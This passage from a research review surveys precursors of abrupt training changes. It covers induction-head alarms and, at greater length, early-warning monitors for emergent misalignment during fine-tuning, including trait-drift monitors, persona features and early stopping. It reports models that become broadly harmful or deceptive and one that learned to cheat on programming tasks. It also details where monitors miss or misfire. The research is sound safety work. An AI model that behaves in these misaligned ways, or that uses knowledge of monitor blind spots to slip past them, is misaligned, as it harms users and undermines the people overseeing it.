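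| Commutator defect (Xu) | Effect of reversing two training steps | 200 to 112,000 steps | Six without weight decay; alarms not counted | Training labels | No |
| ILDR (Golwala) | Separation of classes in the second-to-last layer | From 500 steps late to 14,800 early | None, apart from two that an intervention stopped | Test labels | No |
| Gap in the updates (Xu) | Singular values of a rolling window | No alarm rule | 24 without weight decay, one of which grokked | None beyond training | Language models, but not for grokking |
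| Detached eigenvalues (Park and colleagues) | Eigenvalues outside the random bulk | Not measured for grokking | Settings that prevented learning | None beyond training | Photographs, but not for grokking |
| Weight norm (Howe) | Overall size of the weights | Median of zero after interventions | Yes, with false alarms limited to 5% | None beyond training | No |
| Label-free probe (Howe) | Spectral measurement | 34,200 steps, which a later test did not confirm | Yes; it gave false alarms on new ones | None beyond training | No |

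The language-model results do not show that the gap changes before the loss either. In GPT-2 and a model with 51 million weights trained on children's stories, Xu found correlations of about 0.66 between the gap ratio and the validation loss. Changes in the loss came before changes in the ratio when the window covered 10 updates, but after them when it covered 20. Xu also found that the ratio most closely related to the loss was usually one position below the largest ratio, but identifying it required comparing each ratio with the loss throughout training. A forecaster would have to choose both the window and the ratio before seeing the rest of the run.

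## Induction heads and the circuit that forms before them

For most abrupt changes, a forecaster has to guess which measurement will predict them. But researchers know how induction heads work and which part of the mechanism usually forms first, so they can test that part as a precursor.

### How two attention heads continue a repeated sequence

An attention head gives each position in a text a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, then copies mostly from the values where the match is strongest. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another A. Two heads in different layers work together to predict B:

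1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B to the token just before it. It adds information to B's position that amounts to a label, "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches the label "preceded by A".
3. The key at B's position contains this label, so the induction head attends to B.
4. The induction head copies B to the output, which makes B more likely as the next token.

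Muşat and colleagues explain why the first step is necessary. At the start, B's position holds information only about B, and the second A's position only about A, so the induction head has nothing to match. A standard one-layer transformer can't solve this problem because its heads can't read each other's output.

The mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test it on random ones. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. A head's previous-token score is its average attention to the position just before the current one. Its prefix-matching score is its average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a high prefix-matching score identifies an induction head.

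### The abrupt change and its parts

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. For their large models, this was 1% to 2% of the way through training. In the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts. The loss on the 500th token had been less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th, and the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. (A nat is the usual unit of loss. Lowering the loss by one nat makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable.)

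The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became less likely to predict "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the improvement on long contexts by making the heads easier to form. They altered the transformer so that each key could include information from the token before it. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and models with more layers showed it earlier than usual. The result also suggests that learning the previous-token step normally delays the circuit.

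Parts of the circuit other than the previous-token head also take time to learn. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images from examples in the context, and supplied parts of the circuit artificially throughout training. When they supplied only the previous-token attention pattern, the loss curve hardly changed. When they supplied the first layer's whole contribution, the drop in loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 but was still abrupt. The loss fell smoothly only when the model had a single part left to learn.

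Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer. The same kind of interaction caused the plateau in the two-weight network described earlier. More kinds of image delayed matching, and more possible labels delayed copying. The time between the appearance of the previous-token head and the completion of the circuit may therefore change with the data, which matters to anyone who uses the head to predict when the circuit will be complete.

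### Predicting the date from the training settings

A forecaster can estimate when induction heads will form before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes and context lengths, added public Pythia models, and fitted a formula for the number of updates before the prefix-matching score starts to rise:

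U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates before induction heads form. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, but the model trains on 55% more tokens before they form. Model size made no significant difference in the range from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

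The predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986, but the training settings varied so widely that a formula could correlate this well and still miss individual dates by a lot. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts about step 390. This is somewhat early, since Howe found that the prefix-matching score in these models was still only 0.019 at step 512.

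The statistics of the data mainly determined whether induction heads formed and how strong they became. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared in the context and how reliably the same token followed it again. When reappearances made up a tenth of the tokens, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common reappearances were. In a separate experiment on natural text, changing the amount of repetition had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form.

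The formula uses only the settings B and C, so it gives the same date to runs that differ only in their random seed and cannot predict which will form induction heads first. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds for each of six configurations and found little variation between seeds, so a single date per configuration may be accurate enough for many purposes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Baherwani and colleagues because the two studies measured different events. Baherwani and colleagues found that the step at which Pythia models learned to continue a list depended on both seed and size. A rising attention score in one head shows that part of the mechanism has begun to form, while continuing a particular list requires the model to rank the correct token above every alternative. A forecast of when the attention score will rise can therefore be accurate without helping much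 to predict when the model will continue the list.

### Predicting the date of an individual run

Howe asked whether the previous-token head could predict the remaining differences between seeds. He trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it. Passages also repeated at varying distances, so a model couldn't succeed by always copying from a fixed number of tokens back.

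The alarm went off when a first-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10. Copy advantage measures how much better the model predicts repeated random sequences, and the event was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. Events happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The circuit-based alarm and the best loss threshold ranked the runs equally well, each with a correlation of 0.977, but the circuit alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss threshold. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight, which gave it an advantage, yet it still sometimes triggered after the event. Early improvements in copying were almost uncorrelated with the event's timing (−0.03).

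Howe's forecast intervals, calibrated on 15 of the runs, were typically 300 steps wide and contained all 15 events in the other runs. Before training began, a forecaster who had seen earlier runs but had no alarm could have predicted a range about 1,750 steps wide. The alarm therefore narrows the forecast about sixfold, but only late in the wait for the event.

Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training new models. It predicted that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell within that interval in all ten models that were wider and trained on less repetitive text, and in nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language. These blind tests are stronger evidence than the original 30 runs because he could not adjust the rule to fit them.

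### Runs in which induction cannot form

Howe tested for false alarms on 15 models that should not form the induction circuit. Ten trained on text with no repetition, where induction would not help, and the other five had only one layer, which is too few to form the circuit. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

The test was easier than Howe had intended. He had expected previous-token heads to form in the ten runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but the highest scores in those runs were only 0.036 to 0.061. Each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so a model could predict the next token from the current one without looking further back. Previous-token attention was therefore useful only for induction, which made it an unusually reliable precursor of induction heads.

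Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. In this language, previous-token attention helped with ordinary prediction whether or not the model could learn induction. In ten runs where induction could not form, the alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Natural language is more like this second language than the first, because the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone.

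To fix this, he required both a previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. He chose this rule before seeing the results. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction did form, it correctly ranked all the runs by when that happened, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The ranking is surprising because early copying had been useless for predicting timing in the first language. Ten runs are too few to show whether the difference comes from the language, and a forecaster can't assume the same combination will work as well elsewhere.

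Across all of Howe's experiments, the combined signal gave no false alarms in 33 negative runs. At 95% confidence, this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. That limit assumes that the runs a developer monitors will resemble these 33, most of which came from the easier language. For the harder language, which had only ten runs, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

Another kind of negative run would contain some repetition, but too little for induction heads to form. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, mixed repeated passages into ordinary text at different concentrations. Induction formed in all 10 runs above a certain concentration and in none of the 12 below it. Runs just below that concentration would be a hard test for an alarm, because the circuit might start to form but never finish.

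### A warning that comes at 84% of the wait

The lead of about 975 steps did not stay fixed when the optimizer's settings changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The two blind tests succeeded partly because their changes barely affected how fast induction formed.

Howe then divided the step of the alarm by the step of the event. Over 80 runs, the median ratio was 0.843, and all the ratios fell between 0.739 and 0.898. The event therefore typically comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step. He found this pattern after seeing the data, so he tested it at a new learning rate with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. All five events fell within that interval.

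This weakens the claim that the warning is early. If the event happens at step 6,000, the warning comes at about step 5,060, after 84% of the steps leading up to the event. The absence of a warning is also only weakly reassuring, because if none has come by step 10,000, the interval rules out the event only until about step 11,100.

How useful the lead is depends on when the ability appears. In Pythia, induction appears by about step 1,000 of 143,000. If the same fraction applied, the lead would be about 160 steps, or 0.1% of the run. For an ability that appeared at step 100,000, the same fraction would give a lead of nearly 16,000 steps.

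The new rule is also less precise. After an alarm at step 5,400, it predicts an event between about steps 6,000 and 7,340. That window is over four times as wide as the original 300-step interval and nearly as wide as the range of dates in the first 30 runs. A forecaster who needs a rule that works at different learning rates therefore loses most of the ability to tell seeds apart.

Howe doesn't know why the fraction is about 0.84, but suggests that different things the model could learn compete for the gradient. A simpler explanation for part of the regularity may be that a lower learning rate slows all of training equally, which would keep every milestone at the same fraction of the total time, whether or not it helps cause the event. The exact value depends on the thresholds for the alarm and the event, so another lab would have to measure its own.

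### What public checkpoints can and cannot test

Howe checked the order of events in models he had not trained. The table shows the last checkpoint before each family passed his threshold of 2 nats.

| Models | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copy advantage (nats) | Next checkpoint tested, with the ability present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (five models) | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
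| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

In all three families, the previous-token head was present before the induction ability. This is evidence that the order is not limited to small models or artificial languages. All of these models eventually acquired induction, so the results do not show how often a previous-token head forms without induction following.

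For OLMo, which trained with about 4 million tokens per update and contexts of 2,048 tokens, the formula based on batch size and context length would put the start of the change at roughly 1.3 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because they thought its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the change. However, Howe's measurements show that copying was still weak at 8 billion tokens. The two studies define the change differently, but a gap this large suggests that the formula may not apply to every model family.

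Public checkpoints are too far apart to test forecasts for individual seeds. The PolyPythias include several seeds per size, but van der Wal and colleagues saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction appears. Runs that formed induction heads at steps 600 and 900 would look almost the same in the saved checkpoints. To test the forecasts, someone would have to retrain the models and save checkpoints every few steps during this period.

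Dong nevertheless used public models to predict dates. He fitted a formula based on the previous-token score to five Pythia models, fixed its constants, and applied it to six other models. The median error was 5%, and between 4.4% and 13% under other definitions of the date. When random heads replaced the previous-token head, the error was 42.5%, so the previous-token head contains information about timing. But Dong estimated the true dates by interpolating between checkpoints. Neighboring Pythia checkpoints are almost a factor of two apart at this point in training, too far apart to confirm an error of 5% directly.

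*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) used Pythia checkpoints to test whether the weights give an even earlier sign. It looked for a rotational pattern in the eigenvalues of the matrix that determines where a head attends. In both models tested, the pattern appeared as the previous-token score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. At step 512, the future previous-token head ranked near the bottom on a related measure of rotation, so a forecaster could not have picked it out by that measure. For this circuit, measuring where heads attend gave an earlier sign than the eigenvalues did.

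### The local learning coefficient and stages of development

The previous-token score works only if the forecaster already knows the circuit. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a more general measure of how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a minimum, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like

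V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is another property of the minimum's shape. With a single weight and the loss w², weights between −√ε and √ε qualify, so λ is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. A lower LLC thus means a flatter and, in this sense, simpler solution.

For a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how much higher their average loss is. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the LLC briefly leveled off, then looked for what had changed in each:

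| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows another |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No major change identified |

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into meaningful stages without any information about the circuit, and other seeds gave similar divisions. But they drew the boundaries after training, from a smoothed curve. During a run, a developer can't tell a brief plateau from a lasting one until later checkpoints arrive, and the LLC alone would not show what will change in the next stage. The study had no alarm rule or negative runs, so it provides no lead time or false-alarm rate. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the measure to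 individual heads, which could help locate a change.

Another measurement by Hoogland and colleagues might give earlier warning. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions in the model's internal state, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. However, the researchers identified these heads by working backward from the finished circuit. Li measured similar connections in Pythia and found that they strengthened only when induction itself did.

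*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied a related measure from the same theory: how strongly one training example affects the loss on another. In theory, this influence can peak when the old and new solutions are equally probable, which is halfway through the change, so it is likely to reveal a change already under way rather than forecast one.

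### Precursors of other abilities

Few other abilities have a precursor that researchers have tested this thoroughly. Baherwani and colleagues found that new attention patterns also accompany pattern completion and indirect object identification, such as working out who received something in a sentence with two names. But they found these patterns by comparing checkpoints from before and after the jump in ability, so the patterns help explain the jump but do not predict it.

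Earlier skills might also serve as precursors. Liu and colleagues found that models learn skills in a stable order, and they suggest using that order to check whether a model is developing ahead of or behind schedule. This check doesn't require knowledge of circuits, but nobody has measured how often an expected skill fails to appear after the earlier ones.

Howe acknowledges that most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor. Developers could look for one in a smaller model that already has the ability, then monitor the corresponding parts of a larger model. This would work only if the ability develops similarly in both models. In small transformers, Li penalized particular ways of building the induction circuit, including the rotational pattern found in Pythia. Every model learned induction by another route, 1.4 to 2.9 times later. An alarm based on the rotational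 pattern would have missed the models that learned without it, but one based on the previous-token score could still have detected their previous-token heads.

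## Early signs of emergent misalignment in fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is harder to forecast than induction. The same bad data can make one model broadly harmful and leave another almost unchanged, and researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other subjects. But they have proposed early signs of the misalignment in the gradients, the weights, the activations (the values inside a network as it processes a text) and the model's answers.

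### The standard experiment

Researchers fine-tune a finished chat model on a narrow set of bad examples. The original set pairs 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that have security flaws. Later sets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The researchers then ask the model questions unrelated to the training data, such as what it would do with one wish. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes garbled text.

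The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

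W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank, and α scales the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The experiment suits forecasting research because the runs are short and take little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) needed 43 steps per run in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared with 143,000 for a Pythia model, so they could train many models with more than one seed. Researchers can also easily produce negative runs by fine-tuning on the same requests with good answers.

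However, an alarm might detect only this known difference between the two groups, as with weight decay in the grokking experiments. A harder test uses runs on bad data that never become broadly misaligned, which are common. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, two became misaligned with both seeds, three with one seed, and seven with neither.

### Gradient norms and a rotating adapter

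In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues reduced the experiment to a single rank-1 adapter, so that two vectors contained the whole change to the model. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, along with a spike in the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) and a sudden rotation of the adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to measure the rotation. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the measure is

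c(t) = cosine between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

When the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions, so c is −1. For a right-angle turn c is 0, and for a complete reversal it is +1.

The formula contains v(t+5), so a developer can't calculate the rotation at step t until five steps later. If behavior changes within those five steps, even a perfect rotation signal arrives after the change. The gradient norm is available immediately, but a developer can recognize a peak only once the norm has started to fall.

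In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch found that behavior changed after the gradient peaked, which would leave some time to act. But the peak may not be specific to misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the results, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total behavioral change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A large gradient could therefore reflect a change in style that harmless data would also cause.

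Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce both signals in the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. In the first phase, which lasted about 700 steps, both signals spiked near step 200, but the researchers found no link between the spikes and the rate of misaligned answers. In later phases the rotation rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so an alarm based on it would have gone off many times.

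This evidence against the original finding is limited. Rao and colleagues studied one model and mainly one dataset, and by their description, they measured the rotation in a run with a single rank-1 adapter but the misalignment rates in a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The repeated peaks are a more serious problem for that finding because they appeared in every configuration.

### Drift along trait directions

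Activations may be a better place to look for early signs, because intervening on them can prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf found a small set of "persona" directions by comparing a model's activations on the same answer text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as careful. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a practical remedy.

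Nghiem and colleagues track seven such directions during training. Their traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the direction d for a trait, they give the original model instructions to display the trait or its opposite and take the difference between the average activations. At checkpoint k, they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations to obtain h(k), and calculate the drift:

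Δs(k) = (h(k) − h(0)) · d

A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. A prediction above 6% triggers the alarm. Researchers must first calibrate the forest on fine-tuning runs where they have measured the true rate.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three datasets they had not used for calibration. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.989, which means it scored a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one 98.9% of the time.

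The AUROC of 0.989 measures detection rather than advance warning, because the drift and the measured misalignment come from the same checkpoint. A monitor with no lead time could reach that score. This monitor, the nowcast mentioned earlier, had a median lead time of zero, with checkpoints every ten steps. A test of advance warning would use only checkpoints that are still safe and score how well their drift predicts which runs will be dangerous 30 steps later.

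The monitor's errors hint that such a test might succeed to some degree. All five safe checkpoints it wrongly flagged came from runs that later became dangerous. Llama's average lead on financial advice was ten steps, or one checkpoint.

The date of the event is uncertain, however, because there are so few answers per checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues asked 72 questions once each, so five misaligned answers are enough to classify a checkpoint as dangerous. A checkpoint whose true rate of misaligned answers is 3% will have five or more about 6% of the time, and one whose true rate is 10% will have four or fewer about 14% of the time. A lead of one checkpoint could therefore mean either that the monitor detected the change early or that the questions detected it late.

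The monitor gave no false alarms in the 12 of 36 runs that stayed safe, but the true false-alarm rate per run could still be up to 22% at 95% confidence. These runs were also easy to classify as safe, because they used number sequences with sinister associations, which barely changed the activations.

In a harder experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on reckless advice about extreme sports and, in separate runs, on good advice in response to the same requests. For two of the models, the good advice caused 65% and 72% as much drift as the reckless advice, but the predicted misalignment was only 39% and 21% as high. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.9% of all safe checkpoints. The pattern across traits therefore contains information missing from the total amount of drift. Monitors based on seven random directions missed 44% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test, which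 also supports this conclusion.

The calibration does not transfer to every kind of run. When fine-tuning updated all the weights instead of only an adapter, the monitor missed over a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. The drift in those runs was complete within ten steps, so checkpoints saved every ten steps could not have given early warning. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

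### Hallucination before malice

A warning sign in the model's answers could be detected without access to its activations. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, propose hallucination, or making up facts, as such a sign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, using normal, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of each. Every two training steps, a judge scored the model from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice, an intention to harm or manipulate people.

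In the two medical runs with bad data, hallucination scores rose sharply from step 2. Park and colleagues date the first appearance of malice to steps 14 to 16, about 12 to 14 steps (six or seven checkpoints) later. By step 20, the malice scores were already 31 and 47. Park and colleagues also report that hallucination led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. That is too long to be the gap before malice first appeared, but it may be the gap between later points on the two curves, such as their peaks.

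Even the shorter lead is longer than the trait monitor's, relative to the spacing of the checkpoints. But hallucination is a poor warning sign of malice. In the mathematics runs, hallucination scores also rose above 60 while malice scores stayed below 0.75, so a developer who stopped runs whenever hallucination rose would have stopped these because of a false alarm.

The study has only one run for each combination of subject and data quality, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. A developer could limit the alarm to medical data, but would need to know beforehand which subjects lead to malicious answers. Park and colleagues suggest that formal reasoning offers fewer opportunities for malicious answers, but two subjects are too few to establish this.

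Another, simpler explanation for why hallucination comes first is that bad medical advice and wrong mathematics both consist of false statements, so a model that makes up facts is doing something close to what the data taught it. Hallucination may mainly show that the model is learning the bad data. The model has to learn that data before it can generalize into broader misalignment, but hallucination doesn't show whether it will.

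### A small share of bad data

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues found an internal signal that responds to bad data before ordinary tests do. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions of the model behave better.

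They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. With 5% bad data, the persona feature was already clearly more active than before fine-tuning, but the misalignment score was zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The feature rises at a lower share of bad data than misalignment does, but it may not rise earlier in training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each share and compared the finished models. The model trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned, so an alarm based on the feature would have been a false alarm in that run. Testing whether the feature rises early in training would require measuring it at successive checkpoints of a run that does become misaligned, such as one where half the health advice is wrong.

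For checking data, however, the alarm at 5% would be correct and useful. It could also give early warning if the data got worse during training. For example, if a developer added a new source of health advice in stages, and the share of bad answers in the data rose from 5% to 25%, the feature might reveal the problem during the first stage, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. A rise in the feature's activity is therefore not necessarily a false alarm when a model scores zero, because the test may cover the wrong behavior.

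### What the first training step can predict

Nadaf tried to forecast from the earliest possible point, the first update of the weights. For a set of questions unrelated to the training data, he measured how strongly the model preferred a prepared misaligned answer to a prepared aligned one:

M = average log-probability of the misaligned answers − average log-probability of the aligned answers

Unlike a count of misaligned answers, M has a gradient. Nadaf could therefore calculate how the first step would change it for each question:

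R = ∇M · u, with u = −sign(∇L)

L is the training loss, and u is the direction of the Adam optimizer's first step, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount. A positive R means the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

The calculation predicted later changes well. Across 75 groups of questions, the correlation between R and the actual change in M was 0.77 to 0.80 at checkpoints up to step 375. However, it mostly predicts which questions will shift rather than which runs will become misaligned. M also rose on average when Nadaf fine-tuned on the same insecure code presented as teaching material, a control that produced little misalignment in the original experiment.

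The first step favored misaligned answers about 7% more with the ordinary insecure code than with the teaching version, but this difference did not predict how the models would behave. After training, the judge found misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the ordinary versions and 4.5% to 8.0% of answers from the teaching versions. A first step on harmless chat data raised M even more than one on insecure code, so a fixed threshold for R that caught the insecure code would also flag harmless chat.

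Zhang and colleagues found similar predictability before any fine-tuning. They used a model's activations on each test question to predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance in alignment between questions. A developer could use either method to choose questions on which misalignment is likely to show early, so that the usual behavioral tests would need fewer answers to detect it.

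### Stopping before misalignment appears

A developer with saved checkpoints doesn't need a forecast to avoid a misaligned model. If a test detects misalignment at step 20, the developer can go back to the checkpoint from step 15, but this works only if the model had already learned the task by step 15.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that this was often true of models fine-tuned on insecure code. They saved checkpoints about every five steps and collected 720 answers from each. They defined the last safe checkpoint as the latest one at which the model was not significantly less aligned than a copy trained on secure code. The table shows the seven runs that became misaligned. Its last column shows when the model also began to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

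| Run | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of task learned by then | Last step before truthfulness fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6% | No significant fall |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% | No significant fall |
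| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe step. Misalignment therefore appeared after most of the task had been learned, but this was not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the task by step 8, and its alignment then deteriorated sharply with four-fifths of the run left.

The right time to stop fine-tuning varied too much for a fixed rule to work. Step 24 was safe for one seed of Qwen3-235B but too late for the other. Stopping when the task score levels off would have worked for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for the second Qwen seed, which became misaligned when it still had a quarter of the task to learn. Developers would therefore have to test alignment throughout the run.

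The same runs also test whether falsehood is an early sign of misalignment. In the five runs where both alignment and truthfulness deteriorated, alignment fell first in three, truthfulness fell first in one, and both fell after the same checkpoint in one. Truthfulness also fell in eight runs that never became broadly misaligned. An alarm based on truthfulness would have missed most of the events or sounded too late, and it would have given several false alarms. TruthfulQA doesn't measure the same thing as the hallucination score of Park and colleagues, but these results give little reason to expect the order they found in other settings.

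Early stopping failed on medical data. All 12 models became misaligned before learning 90% of the task, on average after learning about 39% of it. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between reckless medical advice and their test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Some of the misalignment they measured may therefore be the behavior the models were trained to produce.

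Zhang and colleagues found a similar obstacle with financial advice. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model, and no run stayed clearly better aligned than another that reached the same training loss. This is consistent with the results on insecure code, because a task score can level off while the loss keeps falling. The finding suggests that changing the schedule won't by itself let a model learn from the training data without also becoming misaligned.

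A checkpoint that passes the usual test may be less safe than it looks. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints were not available, so they instead reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

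Whether a run stays safe can depend on how long it lasts and which weights can change. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that limits changes to selected internal features. The method prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment came back when training continued. A run that appears safe may therefore have stopped too early to show misalignment.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model learned to write insecure code early in full fine-tuning, but its rate of broad misalignment stayed close to zero at every checkpoint. Treating its success at the insecure-code task as a warning sign of broad misalignment would have given a false alarm.

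If a developer stops fine-tuning too late, further training may reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

### How well the event itself is measured

Repairing a misaligned model can be harder than it looks. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

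Length could mislead a forecaster in the same way. If the bad answers in the calibration runs are shorter than the good ones, a monitor may learn to detect changes in length. Length could also explain the lower gradient norms that Rao and colleagues saw during training on safe advice, because averaging the loss over more tokens makes the gradient less noisy and often smaller. Researchers can avoid the problem by matching the length of good and bad answers before comparing signals.

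The judge's scores are another source of error. Nadaf found that his judge used only about ten different values for alignment, so a rate based on a cutoff of 30 mostly reflected how often the judge chose one particular number. A small change in the answers could then make the rate jump, much as all-or-nothing scoring causes jumps in benchmark results. His log-probability measure avoids this problem, but it covers only answers prepared in advance.

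The coherence requirement can also change when a model crosses the misalignment threshold. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers, five of them misaligned. Its 5% rate is below the 6% threshold that Nghiem and colleagues use. If 25 of the aligned answers become incoherent later in training and are no longer counted, the rate rises to 6.7%, although the model gives no more misaligned answers than before.

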